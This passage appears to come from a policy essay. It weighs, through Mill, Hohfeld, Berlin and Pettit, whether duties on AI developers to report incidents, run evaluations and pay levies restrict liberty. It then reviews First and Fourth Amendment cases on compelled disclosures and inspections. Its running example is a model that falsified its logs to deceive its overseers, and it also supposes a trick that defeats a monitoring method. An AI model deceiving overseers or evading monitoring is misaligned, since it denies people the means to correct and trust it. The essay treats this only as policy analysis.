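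An incident report is much like testimony, since in both cases somebody knows a fact that other people need and cannot easily get elsewhere. In one way the developer has weaker grounds for objecting than a witness does, because the developer built the system that went wrong, while a witness usually just happened to be there. But a report may also expose the developer's own mistakes, and courts often let a witness refuse to answer in that situation. The moral reason is that it seems cruel to make a human being supply the evidence for his own punishment. It is hard to feel this on behalf of a company, but easier for the engineer who misconfigured the system and now has to write the report.

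A levy looks like a fair share in joint work. Mill adds in a later chapter that each person's share of the burden of defending society from injury has "to be fixed on some equitable principle", but does not give the principle. He also assumes that the work is necessary. A state office that reads incident reports might be necessary or merely useful, and Mill's argument supports a levy for it only if it is necessary.

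Of the three duties, safety evaluations fit least well on Mill's list of acts the state may compel. A witness has only to report what he saw, while an evaluation requires weeks of specialist work to produce new knowledge. It makes more sense to defend evaluations as a precaution required of a risky business, which is how Mill treats hygiene rules and the protection of workers in dangerous jobs.

Even for the acts on his list, Mill wanted "a much more cautious exercise of compulsion" than for ordinary prohibitions. He thought people should generally answer for the harm they do, but for harm they failed to prevent only as an exception, in cases "clear enough and grave enough". Even then, he saw reason to hold back if the person might act better when left to his own discretion, or if trying to control him might cause worse evils than it prevented.

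Both reasons could apply to AI developers. A company that designs tests for its own use may test more thoroughly than one that expects a regulator to read the results, and a company that must report whatever it notices has some reason to notice less. These points depend on how companies actually behave, so reading Mill cannot settle them. An event that could kill more than 50 people is grave by any standard. Clarity is more doubtful, because competent engineers could easily disagree about whether a deceptive model has "materially increased" the risk of a catastrophe.

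### Trade, poisons and the price of a precaution

Most frontier developers sell something, and Mill wrote that "trade is a social act" because anyone who offers goods to the public affects other people's interests. He supported free trade because it produces cheaper and better goods, which he treated as a separate ground from the principle of individual liberty. Although he thought that "all restraint, quâ restraint, is an evil", he held that restraints on trade, when they are wrong, are wrong because they fail to produce the results people want from them. A developer who cites *On Liberty* against compulsory product testing therefore cannot rely on the liberty principle and would have to show that the testing does not work.

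This covers models that a company sells. It does not obviously cover a model that runs only inside the company's own network, like the one that falsified its logs. In the passage relevant to that case, Mill holds that conduct leaves "the province of liberty" once there is definite damage to somebody, or "a definite risk of damage", but that society should put up with "merely contingent" injury for the sake of freedom.

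A model that has already deceived its overseers seems to be a definite risk in this sense, while a general worry that AI might be dangerous looks contingent. Mill's distinction therefore favours duties triggered by an event over duties triggered by the size of a training run. But nobody knows which kind of risk a new model poses until someone tests it, and Mill does not explain whether the state may compel that testing.

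Mill thought that trade laws that make a product impossible or difficult to get, such as a ban on alcohol, infringe the liberty of the buyer, not that of the producer or seller. A rule that delays a model's release for three months keeps the model from the developer's customers during that time, but a duty to report incidents takes nothing away from them.

Mill's main example is the sale of poisons, which people want for useful purposes as well as for murder. He accepted compulsory labels, since a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous. He also accepted a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. If there was no prescription, the law might also require a third person to be present. An honest buyer could still get the poison without much trouble, but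 a murderer would find it hard to use it undetected. Mill rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make the poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses.

The AI duties correspond fairly well to these examples. A transparency report is a kind of label, and an incident report resembles an entry in the register, although it records what the product did rather than why the buyer wanted it. A release condition is closer to the doctor's certificate. A compulsory evaluation falls between the label and the certificate, since it resembles a label that the seller can write only after expensive chemical tests.

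Mill's rejection of the certificate is not a fixed rule against permissions. He might have judged differently if a bottle of arsenic could kill a town rather than a household. David Brink's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that on Mill's view the greater the harm, the lower the probability needed to justify regulation. Mill also accepted licences for pubs. He would have limited the trade to people of known respectability and revoked licences after repeated breaches of the peace, but he opposed limiting the number of pubs just to reduce temptation.

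Mill was wary of letting governments act to prevent crime. He pointed out that almost any legitimate freedom makes some crime easier, so a government that may act against whatever makes crime easier may act against nearly anything. This is a good reason to define an incident narrowly, because an official could describe any capable model as a help to criminals.

Mill's argument about taxing alcohol also applies to the levy. He wrote that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to people who cannot afford the new price, and that a tax meant only to discourage drinking differs from a ban only in degree. But he approved of taxing alcohol to raise money that the state needed anyway. His reasoning distinguishes a levy set to cover an office's costs, as New York's will be, from one set high enough to deter companies from training large models. Even a levy that only covers costs can burden smaller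 companies more. If, to use invented figures, an office cost $20 million a year and five companies paid equal shares, each would pay $4 million. That is 0.8% of revenue for a company with $500 million and 0.04% for one with $10 billion.

### Brown and Lyons on causing and preventing harm

Mill thought his list of compelled acts was consistent with the harm principle, because a person can harm others by doing nothing. The philosopher D. G. Brown disputed this in 1972. C. L. Ten summarizes his argument in The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*. Suppose somebody pushes a man into a river and I fail to pull him out. I may deserve blame, and perhaps punishment, but it does not follow that I caused him to drown. The person who pushed him may have done that. If the state may interfere only with conduct that causes harm, it may not force me to rescue him, and Mill's list contradicts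 his principle.

In *What is Mill's principle of utility?*, Brown (1973) describes the earlier article as attributing to Mill the view that no conduct is even presumptively wrong unless it harms others. Brown did not think Mill had a looser principle in mind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the point about rescue with a test for harm, under which I harm you if I make you significantly worse off than you would otherwise have been. The man in the river would have drowned if I had never come near it, so my failure to help has not made him worse off. Showing that he is worse off than he would be in a world where rescue is compulsory does not show that I harmed him, because by the same reasoning any refusal to give someone a benefit would count as harming them.

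Lyons (1979), in *Liberty and Harm to Others*, interpreted the principle by looking at how Mill applied it, on the grounds that the applications "tell us how it is to be understood". If Mill thought that compulsory testimony and rescue were legitimate, he probably did not mean that the state may interfere only with harmful conduct. On Lyons's reading, the state may interfere whenever this prevents harm to others, even if the person it interferes with is not causing the harm.

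The dispute makes little difference for many incident reports. A company that built and runs a deceptive model is partly the cause of what the model does. Brown's side also has to accept, as Mill does, that the state may restrict conduct that risks harm, and a duty to report is then a condition on a risky activity.

The two readings disagree about a different case. Suppose a developer discovers during a test that a simple trick defeats a monitoring method that it and all its competitors use. It fixes its own system and tells nobody. Six months later, a competitor's model uses the trick and somebody gets hurt. The first company did not cause the injury, just as I did not push the man into the river. If Brown is right about the principle, the state could not have required the company to disclose the trick, but if Lyons is right, it could have.

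None of the three American state laws would require a report in this case, because a weakness a company finds in a test is not an incident under their definitions. The existing laws therefore stay mostly within the narrower reading of Mill. Anyone who wants companies to share near misses and weaknesses that threaten other people's systems needs the wider reading or a justification other than the harm principle.

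Scholars still disagree about which reading is right. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a recent paper, replies to Mark Tunick, who argued in 2024 that Mill would interfere only with the immediate cause of a harm. Tunick relied partly on Mill's evidence to a royal commission in 1870 about laws that restricted prostitutes to control disease. Mill objected that the laws did not target the male clients, who were the ones infecting innocent people. The paper answers that Mill objected to singling out the women and was prepared to accept examinations of both the women and their clients. It adds that Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, even though the immediate cause of a burglary is the burglar.

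The reply seems convincing, but the paper concedes that it does not prove Lyons right, because an intermediate position would let the state interfere with anyone who is part of the chain of events leading to the harm. That position would cover a developer whose customer misuses its model, but probably not the developer who kept quiet about the monitoring trick.

The wider reading also needs a limit. Without one, it would justify Ten's example of a "survival lottery", in which the state picks a healthy person at random and uses his organs to save several patients. This would prevent more harm than it caused. Ten doubts that Mill would have accepted the lottery, because in all of Mill's examples the burden on the person is slight, the harm prevented is grave, and the person can go back to what he was doing afterwards. If the state makes a man stop fishing to save someone from drowning, it interrupts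 his fishing but does not prohibit it.

The case of a fisherman who rescues one man and then goes back to fishing is very close to what supporters of reporting duties have in mind, and a report within 72 hours fits it well. The duties behind the report fit less well, because a developer needs logs, monitoring and staff to read them every day of the year. That ongoing cost of being in the business may be perfectly reasonable, but the comparison with a rescue does not show that it is.

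Levies are a problem for both readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person's failure to contribute to a public good usually does so little damage, spread over so many people, that it hardly counts as harm. This objection is weaker when there are very few contributors. If five companies share the cost of an office equally and one refuses to pay, the office loses a fifth of its budget. Even so, the state could find that money elsewhere.

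Brink's solution for Mill is to say that the harm principle protects only basic liberties, such as conscience, expression, association and the choice of how to live. A modest payment for a public good does not restrict any of these, so the state needs only an ordinary argument that the payment does more good than harm. But Mill would then have much less to say against business regulation of any kind. Mill's text suggests another answer. He lists bearing one's share of the burden of defending society separately from not injuring others, and bases it on the protection that each person receives. This is close to the principle of fair play, whose critics include, most notably, Robert Nozick.

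### What the developer may still do

Some of the disagreement disappears if one says exactly what the law has changed. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld provided a vocabulary for this in *Fundamental Legal Conceptions* (1919). In his terms, a person has a "privilege" of doing something, now more naturally called a "permission", when he has no duty not to do it. A person can have both a permission and a duty to do the same thing. In Hohfeld's example, a man who has promised a neighbour that he will walk onto his own land is both permitted and obliged to go there.

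Here is what happens to a developer's permissions when its model falsifies the logs, first under New York's incident-reporting duty taken alone, and then under an imaginary release condition:

| Act | With no law | With the reporting duty | With the release condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training models | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Releasing a model | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden until the model passes |
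| Reporting the incident | Permitted | Permitted and required | Permitted |
| Keeping quiet about the incident | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

The reporting duty removes the developer's permission to keep quiet, so it is false that the developer has lost nothing legally. It may still carry on with its business, however, and the two sides are often talking about different permissions.

A developer loses the permission to stay silent only if it trains a model above the legal threshold. The law therefore forbids only the combination of training such a model and keeping quiet about what it does. Mill's witness had no comparable way to avoid his duty, since he could hardly have arranged not to see the crime. This difference counts in favour of the developer's duty, but only to a degree, because a state could attach a ruinous condition to training and still truthfully say that training was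 permitted.

Hohfeld also identified a mistake that companies make when they claim a right to run their business as they see fit. He found it in an opinion by the English judge Lord Lindley, who began with a man's liberty to deal with others, started calling it a right, and concluded that everyone else had a duty not to prevent him. That duty does not follow from the liberty alone. Hohfeld gives the example of the owners of a shrimp salad who tell a man that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to let go of the dish. The man has permission to eat the salad, but the owners have no duty to help him do so.

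Similarly, the fact that no law used to forbid silence does not show that the state had a duty to let developers stay silent. Hohfeld calls whether such a duty exists "ultimately a question of justice and policy". Nor does it follow that the state may take a permission away whenever it likes.

The table leaves out the duties that officials may add later, so a developer with few duties now could eventually have many. New York's new office, for example, can write further reporting requirements. In Hohfeld's terms, the office has a "power" and the developer a "liability", meaning that the office can change the developer's legal position.

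### Closed options and unchecked power

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, thought that every coercive law restricts liberty, even a good one. He concludes in *Principles of the Civil Code* that there is always one reason against any such law, so whoever proposes one must show a specific reason for it that is "more weighty than the general reason against every law".

Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) gives the best-known version of this view. Berlin writes that I am free to the degree that "no man or body of men interferes with my activity". Negative liberty therefore depends on which options are open to a person, whether or not he wants to take them. On this account, a reporting duty restricts even a developer that would have reported the incident anyway, because it removes the option not to report.

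A fine for staying silent restricts a company's negative liberty even if the company can easily afford it. One might object that a company with $500 million in revenue can still stay silent, pay New York $1 million and hardly notice. But it can no longer stay silent, keep the $1 million and remain within the law. Negative liberty comes in degrees, so a fine can reduce it without making silence impossible, and a higher fine would reduce it further.

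The more serious problem with the account is that it establishes so little. Laws against fraud and dangerous driving also remove options. If the point is only that a reporting duty belongs with those laws, supporters can agree and go on to explain why the duty is worth having. Bentham certainly thought his one reason was not hard to outweigh, since he spent his life drafting laws.

A rival tradition holds that power is objectionable because it puts people at someone's mercy. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit have done the most to revive it. Skinner's lecture *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books, challenges the conventional view that freedom is always the absence of constraint. The standard counterexample is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. On the conventional view the slave is free, but he depends every day on his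 master staying kind. Pettit calls the opposite condition non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power, whether or not anyone uses it.

A law need not reduce freedom, as Pettit defines it, if the people subject to it adequately control those who make and apply it. New York's reporting duty meets this condition reasonably well. An elected legislature passed it, it defines the events it covers, it caps the penalty, and a company can dispute an alleged violation in court. The office's power to add requirements is more worrying. Whether that power dominates anyone will depend on whether the office must publish its proposals, give reasons and face judicial review.

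The White House's demand that companies disclose incidents "immediately" does much worse on Pettit's account, because nobody outside the government can say what it covers or what would happen to a company that refused. The two accounts rank these measures in opposite orders. If officials never act on the demand, it interferes with developers less than a statute with fines does, but on Pettit's account it is still the bigger threat to their freedom.

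Non-domination also gives supporters an argument that negative liberty does not. If only the developer knows that its model has escaped its controls, and it alone decides whether to tell anyone, then the people the model could harm are at the developer's mercy. This is true even if the developer acts responsibly, just as a slave with a kind master is still at the master's mercy. A duty to report limits the developer's power over those people.

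Critics fairly object that Pettit's account fails to count some obvious restrictions as losses of freedom. On his account, the state does not dominate a man imprisoned after a fair trial under a democratic law, yet it would be strange to tell him that he is free. Pettit answers that such a law conditions a person's freedom without compromising it. The distinction is real, but in drawing it Pettit concedes that the law has taken away options, which was Berlin's point. In practice, a right to go to court is also a good check for a company with a large legal staff but a poor one for a small company.

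### Whose liberty it is

So far this section has compared the developer to Mill's witness and Berlin's man in front of a door, as if a company were a person. Mill derived the freedom to unite from the liberty of individuals, "within the same limits", and did not give associations a separate liberty. People who form a company therefore gain no freedom to harm others that they lacked before. Mill's reasons for valuing liberty also concern human beings, who usually know their own interests best and develop by making their own choices, while a company has no life of its own to plan.

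If that is right, we need to ask which people lose something when a developer has to test or report. The shareholders lose a little money. If an evaluation cost $5 million, for example, a company with a billion shares would spend half a cent per share. The executives lose some discretion over when the public hears bad news, but they had that discretion because of their jobs, and a decision about other people's safety was never part of their private lives. The engineers have to write the report, which their employer could already have told them to do.

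A law that restricts the company may even give more freedom to the engineer who found the falsified logs. Without one, a confidentiality agreement and a nervous manager might have kept her quiet. California's whistleblower protection gives her the option to speak up, and a duty on the company makes it harder for anyone to order her to conceal the incident.

Founders of a small laboratory have more to lose, because the research may be the main project of their lives. A duty to publish their views on catastrophic risk also comes close to restricting the freedom of opinion that Mill cared about most. The state laws partly reflect this by exempting smaller companies from most duties.

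Some people think this approach underestimates companies. A company can follow a policy that none of its directors would have chosen alone, and the public blames OpenAI or Anthropic for an incident as a company, not just the individuals who work there. If a company can be guilty, perhaps it can also be unfree. But the second claim doesn't have to follow from the first. Holding companies responsible and leaving them free can both be justified by their benefits to people, since responsibility makes the people in a company more careful and freedom lets the company make things that people want.

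A government could abuse this argument by claiming that a newspaper or a church is only an organisation, so closing it would restrict nobody's liberty. That would be absurd, because the members speak and worship through the organisation. The liberty a company derives from its members can still be strong, depending on what they are using the company to do. A duty to publish a particular opinion about AI would restrict freedom of conscience much more than a duty to report an escaped model, which restricts it very little.

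### The claim that nothing is lost

On Bentham's and Berlin's accounts, a duty to cooperate restricts a developer's liberty. On Pettit's, the claim that it does not can be defended when a clear statute imposes the duty and the company can afford to appeal, but is false when an official simply demands compliance. If only the liberty of human beings counts, requiring a report from a large listed company restricts almost no liberty, while requiring one from a small laboratory restricts more.

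The usual argument that a duty to act does not restrict a developer's liberty fails on every account of liberty. It holds that the developer may still train and sell its models, but one could say the same in defence of a $10 billion levy. A duty is not illegitimate just because it restricts liberty, or laws against fraud would be illegitimate too.

Supporters would do better to admit that these duties take away some liberty and argue that the loss is small. The argument is easiest to make for reports about a danger that the company itself created. For evaluations, supporters also have to show that the tests find things worth knowing. Mill's harm principle helps them least with levies, where they need to explain why these companies, rather than taxpayers in general, should pay.

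## Legal limits on compelled reports and inspections

A duty to report can be morally justified and still be unlawful. In the United States the main obstacle is the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has long held that this freedom includes a right not to speak, and that companies have this right too. When a state makes a developer write and publish a document, it regulates the developer's speech, so a court can block the law even if complying would take only a few hours.

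Of the two recent rulings that matter most for AI safety reports, one concerns the data used to train AI models and the other concerns large companies' effect on the climate. Applying them to safety reports requires knowing how judges decide such cases.

### Three standards for compelled speech

Courts judge compelled speech, meaning speech that the state forces someone to make, by one of three standards. The choice often decides the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, a commentary for the research group LawAI, describe them roughly as follows:

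| Standard | Where it applies | What the state must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, to laws that dictate what someone says | The law is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests" | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The state's interest is substantial, the law directly advances it, and the law is no more extensive than necessary | The law may survive |
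| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

Two Supreme Court cases gave the lower standards their names. *Central Hudson* (1980) concerned a New York ban on advertising by electricity companies. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Court held that if a lawyer's ad said clients who lost would owe no fee, Ohio could require the ad to add that they might still owe court costs. The Court reasoned that the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because the information is useful to consumers, so an advertiser has little protected interest in withholding facts they need.

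Suppose a state required every developer to publish the number of people its models had injured. Under *Zauderer*, the state would need little more than a reasonable justification. Under *Central Hudson*, it would have to show that publishing the number actually benefits someone. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work.

A state that wants either of the easier standards must persuade the court that the disclosure is commercial speech, which judges define differently. The narrow definition covers only speech that proposes a transaction, such as an advertisement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and much of the western United States, also includes compelled information about a possible transaction.

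Judges have also become stricter about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to a California law on notices in pregnancy centres, because the notices dealt with abortion. Later Ninth Circuit panels refused to apply it to cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about the danger. But in 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. People also disputed whether phones were dangerous, but the notice only described the guidelines, so it could be true either way.

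Scientists disagree about catastrophic risk from AI at least as much as they do about weedkiller, so a state that made developers print "this model could cause a catastrophe" on their websites probably couldn't rely on *Zauderer*. The three state laws instead make companies write about catastrophic risk in their own words, but two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024 show that such requirements can also be open to challenge. One blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The other blocked a duty on online services to report the risks that their products posed to children, because it required companies to "opine on and mitigate" the risk of harmful content (court quoted in Sokhansanj and Arnold).

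### xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect.

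xAI argues in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the Supreme Court in a dispute about an Oregon law on drug prices, that the right to stay silent covers facts as well as opinions. It accepts that a state may make an advertiser add a fact to stop an advertisement from misleading people. But it contends that a company that is not advertising anything is not engaged in commercial speech, so a law that makes it speak should face strict scrutiny. xAI adds that *Central Hudson* was about restricting speech and that the Supreme Court has never applied its standard to compelled speech.

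xAI is most persuasive when it asks where the state's power would end. If it is enough that buyers would find the information useful, a state could make Hermès explain how it decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or make Goldman Sachs publish the working hours of its junior bankers.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief on California's side with 28 scholars and civil society groups, replies that xAI has left out the word "usually". The Supreme Court said that commercial speech is "usually defined" as speech that only proposes a transaction, which leaves room for other kinds. To xAI's complaint that it has no economic reason to publish the summaries, the group answers that tobacco companies have no economic reason to print health warnings either, and that hardly any required label would survive if a company's reluctance were enough to defeat a disclosure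 law. This seems right, but it does not establish where the state's power ends.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, also opposes xAI. The Institute argues in its brief, summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about commercial products circulate, provided the laws do not unduly burden the company's own speech. It is concerned that a few large developers control what anyone can learn about systems that now shape much of what people read. Its argument is based on the interests of listeners, as *Zauderer* was, while xAI's is based on those of the speaker.

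On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law while xAI's challenge to it continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his order. He found that the required summaries of training data were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. For example, someone who wants medical answers might like to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California really wanted to influence what its models say about politics, but the language about bias it cited came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and the statute does not mention bias.

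Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Still, evidence might later show that they help very little, or that the state asks for more than it needs. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning but had not shown that it was likely to, which it needed to do to stop the law in the meantime.

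California won, but under a standard that requires it to prove the law is useful. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries, and that OpenAI's is particularly general. A general summary is unlikely to reveal a trade secret or tell consumers much, so California could find it harder to prove the law is useful if companies comply this way.

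Bernal also rejected xAI's claim that the law was too vague to obey, since the statute lists what to include in the "high-level summary." Vagueness is a separate ground for challenging a law, and it could matter for incident reporting. The state laws define an incident in some detail, though the meaning of "materially increased catastrophic risk" is open to dispute. If Congress enacted the White House's demand for reports of "incidents" word for word and added penalties, a company would have a much stronger vagueness claim than xAI has.

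The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, a question xAI also raises. The law remains in force for now.

A narrow ruling would affect only disclosures about training data. But if the judges accept xAI's account of compelled speech, the disclosure duties in California, New York and Illinois could all be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer on the brief supporting California, told Transformer he expects the courts to favour the state. Sokhansanj also thought xAI faced significant hurdles, and that its arguments seemed aimed at appeals courts and perhaps the Supreme Court.

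The Supreme Court may settle the definition of commercial speech first, in a challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies report and justify their prices. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law in 2025 on its broad view of commercial speech, and Bernal relied on that decision. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that the Supreme Court has asked the federal government whether to hear the drug companies' challenge. If the Court takes the case and adopts the narrow definition, California will need a new defence for AB 2013.

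### Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

Nine days before the xAI hearing, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

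A divided panel treated the reports differently depending on what companies had to write in them. It let California require companies to report emissions from their own facilities and from the energy they buy. The majority held that these reports were commercial speech because they were factual, concerned the company's own operations and mattered to investors. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", since high emissions may signal a risk of lower returns. The court added that no company had to accept blame, assign moral significance to its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

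The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* standard was available. It accepted California's aims of giving investors accurate data and reducing emissions, and credited studies showing that companies cut emissions by about 7% to 8% when they had to report them. The business groups suggested that California could cover only public companies or estimate the emissions itself, but the court did not think the law was too broad for failing to do so. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), California's third aim, preventing misleading environmental advertising, failed because the record did not show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled anyone.

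The court took the opposite view of indirect emissions, such as those of suppliers and customers. Other people produce these emissions and hold the data, so the court found the reports too remote from the company's own business to be commercial speech. The requirement therefore faced strict scrutiny and probably failed it. A company would have to collect figures from everyone in its supply chain or rely on industry averages. Neither method was accurate enough to justify the duty when California could encourage voluntary reports or make its own estimates. The state also had no relevant evidence that reporting indirect emissions reduces them.

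The court viewed the climate-risk reports least favorably. According to Morrison Foerster, it objected that companies would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and reputational damage, and say how climate change should affect their strategy. WilmerHale quotes the majority as calling these "subjective ideological assessments". The court thought California could have pursued its aims with less burden on speech, for example by regulating emissions directly.

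This is a preliminary ruling about who is likely to win. The trial court must still decide whether the indirect-emissions duty can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it cannot, the acceptable reporting duties may be struck down too. A legislature that combines legally safe and legally risky disclosure duties in one AI bill should at least state that each remains in force if the others are struck down.

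*Sanchez* also partly answers the question about Birkin bags. A state has a good case when it asks a company for facts about the company's own operations, can name a decision that the facts would inform, and has evidence that disclosure works. Under this approach, Goldman Sachs might still have to publish its bankers' hours, but it would probably not have to say whether they are fair.

### Facts and judgments in AI safety documents

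The incident report resembles the direct-emissions report more closely than any other document the state AI laws require. For the model that falsified its logs, the company would mostly report what the model did, when, and whether the company was using it internally. These are facts about an event in the company's own systems. The company does not have to say that it was at fault or that the state was right to worry about AI.

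The harder part is explaining why the event qualifies, because the company has to say that the model's deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of a catastrophe. This is partly a judgment, and a company could object that it would never choose to say this about its own product. A state could avoid the problem by requiring companies to report any case in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, and having its own officials assess the risk. Companies would then file more reports, some of them trivial, but state fewer opinions. This follows Sokhansanj and Arnold's general advice to ask for facts and avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

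A requirement to publish a risk assessment is more vulnerable to legal challenge because the assessment mixes facts with predictions and judgments. A summary might state that a model answered 62 of 100 difficult virology questions correctly, that outside testers spent three weeks on it, and that the company considers the remaining risk of a catastrophe acceptable. The score and the length of testing are facts that a customer or investor could use. The last statement combines an uncertain prediction with a judgment about how much danger the public should tolerate.

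A state could reply that engineers routinely make such predictions, and that an estimate of whether a bridge will collapse is not an ideological statement. The climate-risk reports also asked about future laws and lawsuits, whereas an AI risk assessment mostly concerns what a product can do. But the 2024 ruling on children's safety also concerned the risks of a company's own products, and the court still applied strict scrutiny. The state could distinguish that case too, since deciding which content is harmful to children involves judging other people's speech, while testing whether a model can help make a pathogen mostly does not. Under existing case law, courts would probably uphold a duty to publish test results but might well strike down a duty to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk.

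If a court applied strict scrutiny, the state could easily show that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that publication was necessary, because it could ask for the same assessment in private or test the models itself.

Safety frameworks are harder to classify. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a company's existing terms of service and moderation policies might be commercial speech, since publishing them only reveals policies the company already has. A framework looks similar once a company has written one, and xAI published its own on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. But the statutes define catastrophic risk and list what a framework must discuss, so a developer that considers such risks fanciful must still write a public document about them, in a structure the state chose.

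Even if the duty to publish a framework fell, the duty to follow one might not. A rule that a company must test its models and secure their weights regulates what the company does, and a state can generally impose such rules without meeting any of the three compelled-speech standards. The argument about direct regulation in *Sanchez* therefore has an odd consequence. A court might find that a state should have banned dangerous releases instead of making companies write about them, although a ban takes away far more of a developer's freedom to run its business. The Constitution gives speech more protection than it gives most business decisions. (Developers might answer that releasing a model is itself a form of speech, in which case a ban would face a First Amendment challenge of its own.)

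### Reports that only a regulator sees

California's confidential incident reports are probably easier to defend, since the company does not have to address the public. Businesses already have to send the government tax returns and workplace accident reports, and courts would be reluctant to adopt a legal theory that threatened those requirements.

Some case law supports this view. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), a federal appeals court in Washington rejected an investment manager's objection to disclosing its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and emphasised that the Commission, not the public, was the audience. xAI draws a similar distinction in its appeal, arguing that the Oregon ruling does not support AB 2013 because Oregon's law requires companies to report to an agency, while AB 2013 requires them to address the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology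 answers that Oregon's agency then publishes what it receives, except for trade secrets. That answer helps California defend AB 2013, but xAI's distinction would help the state defend a requirement to file confidential incident reports. However, xAI has not accepted that requirements to report to agencies are generally safe from constitutional challenge, since it told the Supreme Court that Oregon's law also deserved strict scrutiny.

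Confidentiality does not fully protect a reporting requirement from a First Amendment challenge. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked California's requirement that companies write reports on risks to children, although the statute kept those reports confidential. California raised this point, but the court replied that the state was still forcing companies to create the reports and had cited no authority for ignoring the First Amendment when the public would not read them.

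Courts treat a compelled disclosure as commercial speech because it informs buyers or investors, but a confidential report informs neither. A judge who applied the categories mechanically could therefore conclude that a private report to a safety office deserves strict scrutiny while a public one does not. The better view is that an ordinary factual report to a regulator needs much less justification than a public statement, but the Supreme Court has not settled the point. For now, a state is safest if it asks only for facts, even when it promises to keep them secret. Confidentiality will probably help most with assessments that contain opinions.

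### Inspections

An office that receives an incident report may want to inspect the developer's logs. The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, protects business premises and records as well as homes.

Los Angeles used to require hotels to keep a guest register and show it to the police on demand, and it made refusing a crime. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four because hotel owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before facing a penalty for refusing it. The Court did not question the duty to keep a register. It also said that the police could use an administrative subpoena, which an official can issue without showing that anyone has committed a crime and which the hotel can ask a judge to cancel. If officers reasonably suspected that someone would tamper with the register, they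 could guard it until a hearing.

A state can require a developer to keep monitoring logs and can demand to see them, so long as the developer may object to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. In closely regulated industries, officials may inspect without a warrant under rules that limit their discretion. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*, the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Frontier AI has had its own state laws for little more than a year, so it does not clearly qualify. A model that was actively attacking other computers could still justify immediate entry, because courts have long allowed searches without a warrant in emergencies.

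The Illinois audit raises a less familiar issue because the state requires the audit but the company hires the auditor. A court might regard the auditor as acting for the state. Even so, the company chooses the auditor, can control how the auditor sees its documents, and can contest any penalty in court, so the rule looks much safer than the one in Los Angeles.

### Self-incrimination

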